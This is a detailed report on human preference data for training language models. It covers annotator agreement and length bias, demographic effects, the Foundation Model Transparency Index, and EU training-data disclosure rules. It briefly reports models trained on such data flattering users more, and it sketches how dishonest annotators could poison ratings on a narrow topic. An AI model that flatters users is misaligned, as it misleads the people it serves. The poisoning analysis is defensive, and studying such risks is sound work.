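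The developer can get the same result for less money by asking two annotators and bringing in a third only when they disagree, which happens 42 per cent of the time. This takes an average of 2.42 judgements per pair instead of three. The developer could also spend the $30,000 on single judgements of 30,000 different pairs, which would give 21,000 correct labels and 9,000 wrong ones. If the errors are random, a reward model can average many of them out, and the larger dataset may well be the better purchase.

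However, annotators' errors are often not independent. Suppose that in 20 per cent of pairs the worse answer is longer and more polished, and each annotator picks the better one only 30 per cent of the time. On the other pairs, each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time. Average accuracy is still 70 per cent, but a majority of three now reaches only 76 per cent, and adding more annotators cannot raise it above 80. On the misleading pairs, the worse answer wins 70 per cent of the time with one annotator and 78.4 per cent with three. These pairs would account for 47 per cent of all errors with single judgements and 65 per cent with majority votes of three. Majority voting would therefore reduce the total number of errors, but a larger share of those left would train the reward model to favour length.

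Participants in *PRISM-X* tended to choose longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant choosing it. Some of the added text was presumably useful, so choosing a longer answer was not always a mistake.

### How models trained on the data performed

To test HelpSteer2, NVIDIA trained the same Llama 3 model on different datasets and measured how often each resulting reward model gave the better of two answers a higher score. On RewardBench, then a standard test, the model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for the volunteer-made Open Assistant collection, 73.9 per cent for Anthropic's 2022 data and 66.1 per cent for the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 did better than Anthropic's dataset despite being less than a tenth of its size. But it also contained answers from newer models,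 so careful annotation may not explain the whole difference. NVIDIA stopped using RewardBench a year later, partly because the best models were scoring above 95 per cent.

HelpSteer3-Preference offers a rarer opportunity to compare data from two suppliers. NVIDIA trained one reward model on the English data from Scale AI's annotators and another on the multilingual data from Translated's annotators. When a correct answer and a flawed one were both short, each model preferred the correct one about 85 per cent of the time. When the flawed answer was longer, that rate fell to 59.8 per cent for the model trained on Scale AI's data and 78.3 per cent for the one trained on Translated's.

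The suppliers' annotators also judged differently: Scale AI's most often called one answer "better", while Translated's tended to rate the answers as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, were easier. The second explanation is somewhat less likely because Scale AI's annotators gave strong verdicts on the programming prompts, which came from the same collection. The languages and annotators also differed between suppliers, so NVIDIA would have had to send both suppliers the same prompts to separate these causes.

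The Scale AI data did worse on this test but produced the better chat model. When NVIDIA used the two reward models to train Llama 3.3, the model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the Scale AI data and to 69.8 with the Translated data. The Scale AI data also led to a higher score on MT Bench, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, though the judge's bias toward longer answers could have contributed to that result. A buyer who looked at only one kind of test might have chosen the wrong supplier for its purpose.

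Published guidelines also help to explain odd results. A reward model trained only on the programming data scored 54.8 per cent on coding problems in another benchmark, JudgeBench, barely above chance. Those problems test only whether the code is correct, whereas NVIDIA had asked annotators to consider comments and style as well.

*PRISM-X* tested PRISM more directly, with people as the judges. It trained a small Llama model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. Participants, who did not know which model was which, chose this model's first answer 28.5 per cent of the time and the original model's 22.0 per cent. The other choices went to two versions adapted to the individual participant. The trained model's answers were longer, and adjusting for length removed much of its advantage. The two models trained on PRISM data also flattered users more, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more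 often presented themselves as companions. Training on people's sincere preferences thus produced some behaviour that may not be good for them. Sessions lasted under an hour on average, too short to show whether people would still like these answers after months of use.

### Whether the choice of annotators matters

PRISM first studied this without training any models. It drew groups of participants at random, let each group pick its favourite from 21 existing models, and measured how well that choice suited everyone else. Groups of ten picked a poor model more often than groups of 100. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose models that served the population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white people chose models that served the population as a whole well but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45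 per cent chance of being an American participant's first choice among the models shown. The experiment shows that annotators affect which model a developer would select, but not how much they change a model in training.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested that directly. They recruited 1,095 Americans and Germans through Prolific, and each rated five answers to prompts about gender. Men rated answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups:

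| Ratings used for training | Compared with | Measure | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 percentage points |
| White | Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 percentage points |
| Female | Male | Toxicity | 3.4 percentage points |

These differences are modest but large enough to matter to a developer. "Improvement" is hard to define here because the groups disagree about what counts as emotionally aware. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group. An annotator's politics or sex is therefore a poor predictor of how that person will rate a particular answer. The models were small, and the answers came from one chosen because it had no safety filtering, so the effect on an ordinary assistant could be quite different.

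Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority vote. With roughly three ratings per answer, the full set was about three times as large, which may account for some of the gain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that majority voting has no drawbacks. A vote removes careless ratings, but if 30 per cent of people sincerely find an answer offensive, it removes their opinion too.

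The effect looks smaller at the level of individuals. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated a model trained on their own ratings from two years earlier only 1.5 points out of 100 above a model trained on everyone's. That suggests most of the benefit came from feedback that many people had in common. Both models were trained on data from the people who judged them, so other people might have rated them lower.

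Community Alignment points to another limit, which is that annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. For a separate survey, the polling company YouGov asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that expressed different values. Meta found that English answers from 21 models matched only 41 per cent of the preferences people expressed. The models' answers were nearly always secular and individualist. If all four answers to a grieving user are secular, an annotator who would want a religious one cannot choose it, and recruiting more religious annotators will not help.

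Meta's remedy was to ask a model for several answers at once that represent diverse values. In one test, Meta tried to train a small Llama model towards traditional values. The trained model expressed those values better than the untrained one in 56 per cent of comparisons when trained with PRISM's original answers, only slightly above chance, and in 81 per cent when trained with the deliberately varied answers. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, the test shows what a model can learn from the answers, and human labels would probably give a weaker effect.

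Suppliers can also struggle to recruit the balanced group a developer wants. Meta's supplier invited suitable people, but 69 per cent of those who took part in India were men. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone had to know some English, because the supplier's auditors read explanations in English. Meta reported these problems and identified a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, though it could not balance education as well.

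### Annotators who use chatbots

The best-known estimate of chatbot use among crowd workers is from 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. The study was small, is now old, and covered writing rather than choosing between two answers. Choosing takes less effort, so workers are probably less tempted to use a model, but it also leaves researchers no text to check for signs of one.

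The makers of the public datasets tried to prevent annotators from using chatbots. PRISM discouraged machine-written replies to its survey. NVIDIA allowed search engines but prohibited chatbots. It says both of its suppliers took measures to enforce this, but it doesn't estimate how many annotators used chatbots anyway. Meta audited annotators' written explanations and removed people it suspected of using AI. It removed more than 350 annotators in total for repeated failures, but some had failed attention tests, so the number doesn't measure chatbot use.

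Even moderate chatbot use by annotators would undermine majority voting. If a third of annotators copied their answers from the same chatbot, at least two of the three annotators would be copying in 26 per cent of three-person votes, and the chatbot's answer would win. The copying would also raise agreement between annotators.

Researchers can check a public dataset for signs of misconduct, such as unusual phrasing shared by explanations from supposedly different people, or an annotator whose choices match a popular chatbot's far more often than other people's do. Neither is proof, since some people write like chatbots or agree with them.

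### Checks on a closed model

| Check | Published dataset | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the annotation guidelines | Yes, if included | Only if someone publishes or leaks them |
| Recalculate agreement before filtering | Yes, if it includes every rating | No |
| Retrain without one supplier or group | Yes | No |
| Look for machine-written explanations | Yes, if included | No |
| Test how the finished model behaves | Yes | Yes |

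PRISM's participants compared 12 commercial models without help from the companies, and anyone can measure whether a chatbot flatters its users. But this measurement does not reveal whether the annotators, their guidelines, the reward model or something else caused the flattery. Background information is also scarce. *Decoding Alignment*, for example, found nothing about who annotated GPT-4 or OpenAI's later models.

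Public datasets are a poor substitute for what leading developers buy. HelpSteer2's 10,681 pairs are less than 1 per cent of the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, and even Community Alignment is a sixth the size of Meta's collection. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference come from models that were popular in August 2024, whereas a developer wants comparisons of its own current model's answers. PRISM limited answers to about 50 words. None of the four contains the training environments on which developers now spend heavily. The size of an effect in these datasets, such as the five-point gap between liberal and conservative annotators, is therefore a weak guide to its size in Claude or Gemini.

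The objection about size is weaker than the one about content, since HelpSteer2 outperformed a much larger dataset. Some findings also depend little on how new the models are. For example, filtering will raise measured agreement in any dataset, and annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown.

Publishing data also lets others check results that suit a supplier. *PRISM-X*, which has a co-author who works for Mercor, found that simulated users were a poor replacement for real ones. When GPT-4o played each participant, it identified that person's favourite model at most 40 per cent of the time. The researchers released the human and simulated data together, so others can repeat the comparison.

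Developers have a reasonable motive for keeping preference data secret, because a rival could train on published data without paying for it. This motive is strong for rubrics and environments, but much weaker for old comparisons of a retired model's answers. A developer could release a small sample of those comparisons with the guidelines, the supplier's name and every annotator's vote. If two people judged each of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs and agreed on about 70 per cent, outsiders would know the agreement rate to within three percentage points. At $1 a judgement, those votes would cost $2,000.

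## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: how much developers disclose about human data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers publish about their foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots), including the human-made data used to train them. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology scored the leading companies out of 100 in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

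The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 questions: 34 on what goes into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. Each answer earns one point or none. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on its flagship model at the time. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

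The index weights all 100 questions equally, so a company that names its web crawler gains as much as one that publishes its annotation guidelines. Only three questions deal specifically with new human-made data. A company's total score is therefore a poor guide to how open it is about annotators.

### Three questions about human-made data

The first of the three questions asks for the five largest sources, by volume, of data that people made for the model. A source can be a supplier, such as Scale AI, or the developer's own team.

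Ranking sources by volume can leave out expensive data. Suppose a developer buys a million comparisons from each of five suppliers, at $1 to $10 per comparison, and 20,000 rubrics from a sixth for about $13 million. A complete answer would omit the sixth supplier, even though that supplier received the most money.

The second question is what instructions the developer gave each source. If a supplier manages the annotators, the developer must disclose "the instructions from the developer to this vendor" to earn the point, but not rules that the supplier adds. If Surge AI made its list of websites without Anthropic's involvement, as Anthropic says, Anthropic could have earned the full point without anyone learning that the list existed.

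A developer can earn the point for the third question by stating, for each source, the amount of money annotators are paid, any country where at least a quarter of them live, and the protections they have. It also earns the point "if the developer discloses that it is not aware of data laborer practices".

### What the companies answered

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2025) publishes a report on each company with the company's answers and the scorers' comments. The table covers Anthropic and the seven companies that wrote their own reports.

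| Company | Sources | Instructions | Pay, location, protections | Answer, or reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 1 | Uses only its own team, in Israel |
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | Acquired no new human-made data |
| Writer | 0 | 1 | 1 | Summarises instructions; does not know annotators' conditions |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does not disclose this publicly; no further reason |
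| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | Competitive advantage and intellectual property, for sources |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 0 | Safety and security, for sources |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | No reason |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | No reason |

The other five companies in the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) had total scores between 14 and 32.

Together, the eight companies in the table earned eight of a possible 24 points. IBM received three of those for having no new human-made data, and Writer received one for not knowing its annotators' conditions. The other four points, three for AI21 and one for Writer, were for describing human work. None of the eight companies named an outside supplier of new human-made data.

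OpenAI and Meta, which once described their annotators in detail, entered "Not disclosed" for all three questions. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company one of the 29 points available for data and computing power, awarded for naming its web crawler. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta four of the 12 points on how it acquired data, none of them for human-made or licensed data. Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, the model assessed, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

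Amazon explained how it uses human data but not where the data comes from. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* mentions preference training, as well as tests in which subject experts look for weaknesses in the models. Amazon also says it writes guidelines to train annotators, but it doesn't publish them.

Google answered the questions on instructions and working conditions by citing guidelines it helped develop with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. The guidelines include paying everyone above the local living wage and giving workers verified instructions, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Google says it tested the resulting policies on a few projects before extending them to the wider organisation. It does not say whether they cover raters at suppliers such as GlobalLogic, or how it calculates a living wage.

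Anthropic said that it uses its own teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* explains that the scorers gave no point for the annotator instructions Anthropic had published in earlier research, because Anthropic may no longer use them. That was sensible, since Anthropic's researchers had come to regret telling red-teamers to pick the more harmful answer.

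The scorers were more lenient with AI21, an Israeli developer that sells mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* summarises what annotators look for, including bias, falsehoods and outdated answers, and says they rewrite answers they rate poorly. The scorers accepted this summary in place of the instructions themselves. They also gave AI21 the point for working conditions, though they noted that it had described no specific protections. Members of AI21's data team earn $60,000 to $150,000 a year, or about $30 to $75 an hour for a 2,000-hour year.

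### Points for not knowing

Writer, which also sells to businesses, told the researchers that other companies employ its annotators and that it does not know their working conditions. It still received the point for this question. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* describes how the annotators ranked answers using a rubric for helpfulness, accuracy and the user's intent, after detailed training and feedback on their early work. Anthropic disclosed more about working conditions by pointing to its wellbeing standards for crowd workers. The scorers called this significant information about protections, but gave no point because Anthropic had not stated what annotators earn.

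The rule is defensible because the index measures disclosure, not good conduct, and it is useful to know that a developer has never found out what its annotators earn. Without the rule, Writer might have left the question blank. But the rule also rewards a developer for not asking its suppliers about pay. The researchers could remove this reward and still keep the information by marking such answers "does not know" and giving no point.

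IBM, which scored three points, acquired no new human-made data but paid Scale for licensed data, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. The report does not describe what Scale provided. If it was an existing set of human comparisons, somebody paid annotators to make them, but the index's questions about licensed data cover only what IBM paid Scale. As suppliers resell more datasets, more human work could count as licensed data, and the index has no questions about the people who made that data.

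The quantities developers report are also hard to interpret. Writer reports 20 million pairs of "alignment data", about 14 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. That many human judgements would cost $20 million even at $1 each, so models or public datasets may well have supplied many of the pairs. Writer earned the point for disclosing the size of its data without having to separate human judgements from machine ones.

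A supplier's name doesn't show whether its data is good, since NVIDIA found that the same supplier's data can score well on one test and badly on another. Names are more useful when combined with other information. For example, when hackers broke into Mercor, outsiders could have used a published list of its customers to see which models' training data might be affected.

### Why the average fell

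The first edition had seven questions on data labour. They covered whether people had made any of the data, who employed them, where they lived, what they earned, what instructions and protections they had, and which outside companies were involved. All ten developers disclosed little about this work. Their average score on the whole index was 37.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) assessed 14 developers on the same 100 questions. This time the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which could include information they had never published. The average score rose to 58. Much of the new information on human labour came from companies that said they had used none. Those disclosures were useful, but they added nothing about the annotators who work for other developers.

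The average fell to 40.69 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, however, because the researchers rewrote the questions and made several stricter. They combined three separate questions about pay, location and protections into one, so a developer that disclosed location and protections but not pay could earn two points in 2024 but none in 2025.

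The set of companies scored also changed. Four appeared for the first time in 2025: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each, according to the index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall in the average.

Some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, while IBM and Writer improved considerably under the same stricter questions. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent.

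Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. In the full 2025 ranking, both were in the middle, along with Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

As of early December 2026, the latest edition of the index was from December 2025. A journal published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026, but without new scoring. The index assessed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. Developers' disclosures may have changed less than their models. For example, the scorers found OpenAI's description of o3's training data too unclear to earn a point, and OpenAI reused the part about users and human trainers for its GPT-5.2 models.

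### A different list of things to disclose

In 2023 Casper and colleagues proposed a list of details that developers should disclose to the public, to auditors or to both. They chose details that could reveal risks in the training. The list overlaps surprisingly little with the index's three questions:

| Detail | Casper and colleagues | Index (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the largest sources | No | Yes |
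| Annotators' pay, location and protections | No | Yes |
| Instructions to annotators | Partly, as part of their training | Yes |
| How the developer selected annotators | Yes | No |
| How it chose the examples they judged | Yes | No |
| Quality checks and agreement between annotators | Yes | No |
| How the reward model treated disagreement | Yes | No |
| Tests of the reward model | Yes | No |

The list also covers the type of feedback, pretraining, tests of the finished model, audits, expected failures and plans to correct them. The index's other 97 questions cover topics similar to several of these.

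OpenAI's InstructGPT paper shows how the two approaches differ. It describes how OpenAI screened its annotators and how often they agreed, which Casper and colleagues would want to know, but it would fail the index's third question because it does not give the annotators' pay. By contrast, AI21 earned all three points without giving an agreement rate.

Casper and colleagues' list is more useful than the index for judging how a model learned its preferences, but less useful for investigating working conditions. Most items on the list also reveal less about a company's business. For example, a developer could publish its agreement rate without naming a supplier or revealing any prompts.

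### The reasons for secrecy

Anthropic told the researchers that it withholds details of its sources, which it considers proprietary, to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. This argument has some merit because guidelines can reveal a developer's plans, and a good supplier's name may be valuable to competitors if finding that supplier took months of trial orders.

The argument that disclosure helps competitors is weak for suppliers' names, which are often public already. Journalists have linked most large developers to Surge AI, Scale AI or Mercor, and Mercor names several of its main customers to investors. The argument is also weak for facts such as annotators' countries, their minimum pay or the agreement rate on an old project. It is strongest for current guidelines, which a developer could publish when it retires the model.

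IBM presents openness as good for business. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages the data platforms for its Granite models, sums up the pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". Developers that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on inputs to training as other developers. Business customers may want to know where the data came from before using a model in a bank or hospital. IBM's experience is only a rough guide to what OpenAI would risk by being more open, since IBM had no new human-made data to reveal.

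Anthropic also argued that disclosing the sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That is true, and it applies equally to annotation suppliers, since a developer can name a supplier that treats its annotators badly and keep using it. But journalists, unions and researchers can investigate a developer's relationship with a supplier only if they know it exists.

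AI21 said its contracts prohibit it from naming the companies that license data to it or disclosing what it pays them. The scorers withheld the point for names but awarded the one for payment, because a contractual ban counts as an answer under the conditions for that point. They refused Anthropic the payment point because it had cited competition rather than a contract. But the developer signed the contract and could have asked for different terms. A customer that spends $100 million a year with a supplier is in a good position to insist on the right to name it. Accepting confidentiality clauses as an answer gives developers a small reason to sign them.

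Google said that detailed reporting on training data gives attackers "a roadmap" for reconstructing or manipulating it. An attacker who knew which platform recruits Google's raters could apply for the work and vote dishonestly. Ten dishonest annotators out of 1,000 would cast about 1 per cent of the votes, which should do little harm if those votes were spread evenly across topics. The danger is greater if they concentrate on one topic, since 30 dishonest votes would be a majority on a topic with only 50 comparisons. A published list of suppliers would also show hackers where to look for a developer's data.

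Secrecy gives limited protection here. Thousands of annotators know which platforms they work for, and many can guess the customer. The hackers who reached Mercor did not need a published list. Checking annotators' identities and assigning several annotators to each item protect better against dishonest votes than secrecy does. Google's argument also does not explain why disclosing pay would be dangerous, since an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that raters earn $16 an hour.

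Developers may have other, unstated motives. Low pay is embarrassing, and detailed instructions could help annotators argue in court that the developer is their employer. This is conjecture, since neither motive appears in the reports, but both would explain why companies disclose as little about wages as about trade secrets.

### Disclosure to auditors

A developer can answer many of these objections by showing the details to an auditor in confidence. The auditor would publish conclusions but keep the guidelines, prompts and suppliers' names private. Casper and colleagues included auditors in their proposal, and a developer earns a point on the index by naming at least one financially independent organisation with direct access to its training data.

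IBM named Schellman, which examined its compliance with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard mainly covers whether a company has suitable procedures, so an auditor could certify those procedures without checking whether annotators chose the right answers. AI21, Amazon and Writer said no third party had direct access to their data. Google declined to answer for security reasons, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed nothing.

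A useful audit of preference data would need to do more than provide a certificate. The auditor could compare the developer's instructions with the supplier's to find rules that appear only in the supplier's version, such as Surge AI's list of websites. The auditor could also have a few hundred comparisons judged again and publish the agreement rate calculated before any filtering.

Pay is easier to check because there is a correct answer. If the auditor drew 200 annotators' pay records at random and all of them met the promised minimum, the public could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of annotators earned less. The records would have to include unpaid waiting and time over the limit, or an annotator recorded as earning $16 an hour could have earned much less.

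The supplier holds most of those records, so the developer's contract would have to guarantee access to them, and Anthropic's standard terms do not explicitly do so. The developer would also normally choose and pay the auditor, who might hesitate to publish bad results for fear of losing a client. A regulator or an independent body could choose the auditor instead. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgement, whereas anyone can recalculate the results from a public dataset such as HelpSteer2.

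## Disclosure laws in the European Union and California

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish summaries of their training data, including any data from paid annotators. Reporting to the Foundation Model Transparency Index is voluntary, and most of the companies it contacted in 2025 declined to write a report.

### The European duty and its dates

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including the developers of the main chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Recital 107, part of the Act's preamble, describes this summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights, while taking account of developers' trade secrets.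 Developers must use the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A new model needs its summary by the day it goes on the EU market, while models already on the market when the duty took effect have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies had asked for more time, but IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that the 2026 amendments to the Act kept the August 2026 enforcement date for these duties.

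Some developers did not publish summaries until enforcement was near. The European policy organisation Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and new models from Mistral had all appeared without a meaningful summary. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the market on 11 December 2025 and dated the first version of its summary 30 July 2026, three days before fines became possible. Google's first summary for Gemini 3 Pro is from 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release.

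### Where annotators' work goes on the form

The first part of the form identifies the model and gives the rough size of its training data. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Between them is a list of data sources, and the detail required depends on the source:

| Section | Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
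| 2.2.1 | Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
| 2.2.2 | Other private datasets from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| 2.3 | Websites | Crawlers, dates and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
| 2.4 | Users | Which products the data came from |
| 2.5 | Other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |
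| 2.6 | Anything else | A narrative description |

Annotators' work belongs mainly in section 2.6. The Commission's examples there include "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and human-generated data for reinforcement learning, alongside scanned books and other offline material. The form sets no minimum length for the description, and providers are not asked to name the supplier.

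Human feedback can also be reported in several other sections. If the developer of a tenancy assistant orders 10,000 comparisons of answers to tenants' questions, it reports them in section 2.6. A ready-made set of lawyers' rubrics that the supplier also sells to others would probably count as a private dataset under 2.2.2. Users' ratings of the assistant belong in 2.4, and a model's judgements of its answers belong in 2.5. Synthetic data has its own rules, but the developer must choose one section for every other dataset, so a reader may have to check three sections to find all the human feedback.

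The reported size of the training data reveals nothing about preference data. Developers choose one of three ranges for all their text, and the highest is more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all chose that range for their recent models. If each of Meta's 1.4 million Llama 2 comparisons had contained 1,000 tokens, they would have totaled about 1.4 billion tokens, or one seven-thousandth of 10 trillion. A developer could buy a hundred times as many comparisons and still report the same range.

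### OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) has two passages that could cover purchased human data. In section 2.2.2, OpenAI writes that it worked with third parties to get data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It enters "N/A" where it would have to list any publicly known datasets. In section 2.6, it writes that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" to improve its models on many tasks, and gives the example of data it made with experienced professionals to represent real office and professional work.

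OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is a little more informative than its system card for the same model, which mentioned users, trainers and researchers in a single clause. The form has a separate section for users, and OpenAI now acknowledges that vendors make some of its data. But section 2.6 has only two sentences, and OpenAI does not name the suppliers or disclose the quantity of data, the instructions or the pay. It also does not specify whether the professionals wrote answers, compared them or drew up rubrics. Mercor sells this kind of data and has named OpenAI as a customer, but the summary does not establish that any of Mercor's data went into GPT-5.2.

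OpenAI has probably met its obligation on this point, because section 2.6 requires only a narrative description. For websites, however, the form requires a list of domain names, and OpenAI gives categories such as academic repositories and government resources. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would therefore have a much clearer case against OpenAI over websites than over annotators.

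### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The three other developers have also published summaries. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark.

| Model | Human data in the general description | Section 2.6, other sources |
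|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | "Human-generated text" | Data that OpenAI and its vendors create |
| Claude Opus 5 | Preference data for reinforcement learning | "Acquired physical texts" |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Human-preference data" | Data that Google acquires, generates or gets from its workforce |
| Muse Spark | Work by "external vendor networks" and Meta staff | None |

In its summary, Anthropic discloses that it used preference data but not whose preferences these were. They could have come from users who clicked a feedback button, employees trying out internal models, or other AI models, all of which the summary mentions. They could also have come from annotators, which it does not mention. Anthropic has been clearer elsewhere. Stanford CRFM quotes the Claude 4 system card, which listed "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources. In a notice about model training, Anthropic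 explains that human reviewers evaluate a model's answers for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. In the summary, it may have counted its suppliers' work as private datasets under section 2.2.2, where it mentions data on "diverse domains and content types". Section 2.6, where the Commission put commissioned labelling, mentions only printed material.

Google's description is so broad that it could cover almost any purchase. Google has insisted that the raters at GlobalLogic are not Alphabet's employees, so their ratings would presumably be data that Google "acquires", not data from its workforce. The same summary covers Gemini 3 Pro and seven later models, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so nobody can tell from it whether Google used different human feedback for any of them.

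Meta answered "No" when asked whether it had used any other sources, although it credits vendors with having "curated and enriched" its data. Meta may regard annotation as processing rather than as a source. That might be reasonable for captions added to existing photographs, but it is less convincing for comparisons of the kind Meta bought for Llama 2, where annotators wrote prompts and chose between new answers, so there was no earlier dataset to enrich.

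The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F. The GPT-5.2 summary gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro's gets C+ and C, and the other two each get C and D+. OpenAI's later *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gets the same grades as its GPT-5.2 summary. The grades cover the whole form, most of which concerns web pages and datasets, so they are a poor guide to what a developer discloses about annotators.

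In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab's researchers complained that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. By December 2026 they had found 80 summaries, up from 39 in August, and believed that another 46 models lacked a required one. Enforcement may have encouraged some of the new summaries, but it had not yet led developers to provide the missing detail. The tracker also cites a report in the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office was investigating compliance.

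### What the 2024 proposal asked for

Less than a year before the Commission issued its form, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), researchers at Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, proposed a more demanding one in *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content*. Their form would have required developers to describe how they had their data annotated and how they checked that the annotations were reliable. Developers that used crowdsourcing would also have had to disclose their criteria for recruiting annotators and the specific task they gave them. The form also asked for each dataset's size, its owner or compiler, and its purpose in training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

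Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to explain how it checked its professionals' work and how much data they produced. It might have avoided describing how it recruited them by arguing that hiring selected professionals is not crowdsourcing. Warso and colleagues did not ask about pay either, but their form would have covered much of what OpenAI published about InstructGPT, including the screening test.

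Yacine Jernite, who advised on the proposal, argued in Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* that each kind of training data needs its own documentation, because a single format could obscure the details that matter most for each. Jernite listed data bought from data workers as a separate kind, alongside web pages, licensed works and user data.

The Commission's choice follows from the purpose of the law. Its notice explains that developers must give specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. An illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings needs to know which websites the developer copied, not that annotators had to score 75 per cent on a test. Commissioned comparisons also rarely contain outsiders' work, because annotators write the prompts and the developer's model writes the answers. Contracts like Anthropic's standard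 agreement give the developer the rights to what the supplier creates.

However, annotators sometimes use other people's material. Surge AI's list of permitted websites, for example, included the Mayo Clinic's. If annotators copied passages from it into model answers, the Mayo Clinic would have the same interest in knowing as the illustrator. It would probably not find out from the form, because a few copied pages would hardly put its site among the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content.

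The Commission's notice lists interests besides copyright, including non-discrimination, cultural diversity and researchers' freedom to study a model's risks and limitations. These interests support disclosing more about annotators. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on the ratings of different groups behaved measurably differently, so a company choosing a model for customers in five countries has a reason to ask whose ratings shaped it. The form has a field for national or demographic characteristics of the training data, but developers must fill it in only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. Meta entered "N/A" in this field, and OpenAI used it to describe the range of topics, regions and formats in its data.

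### California's AB 2013

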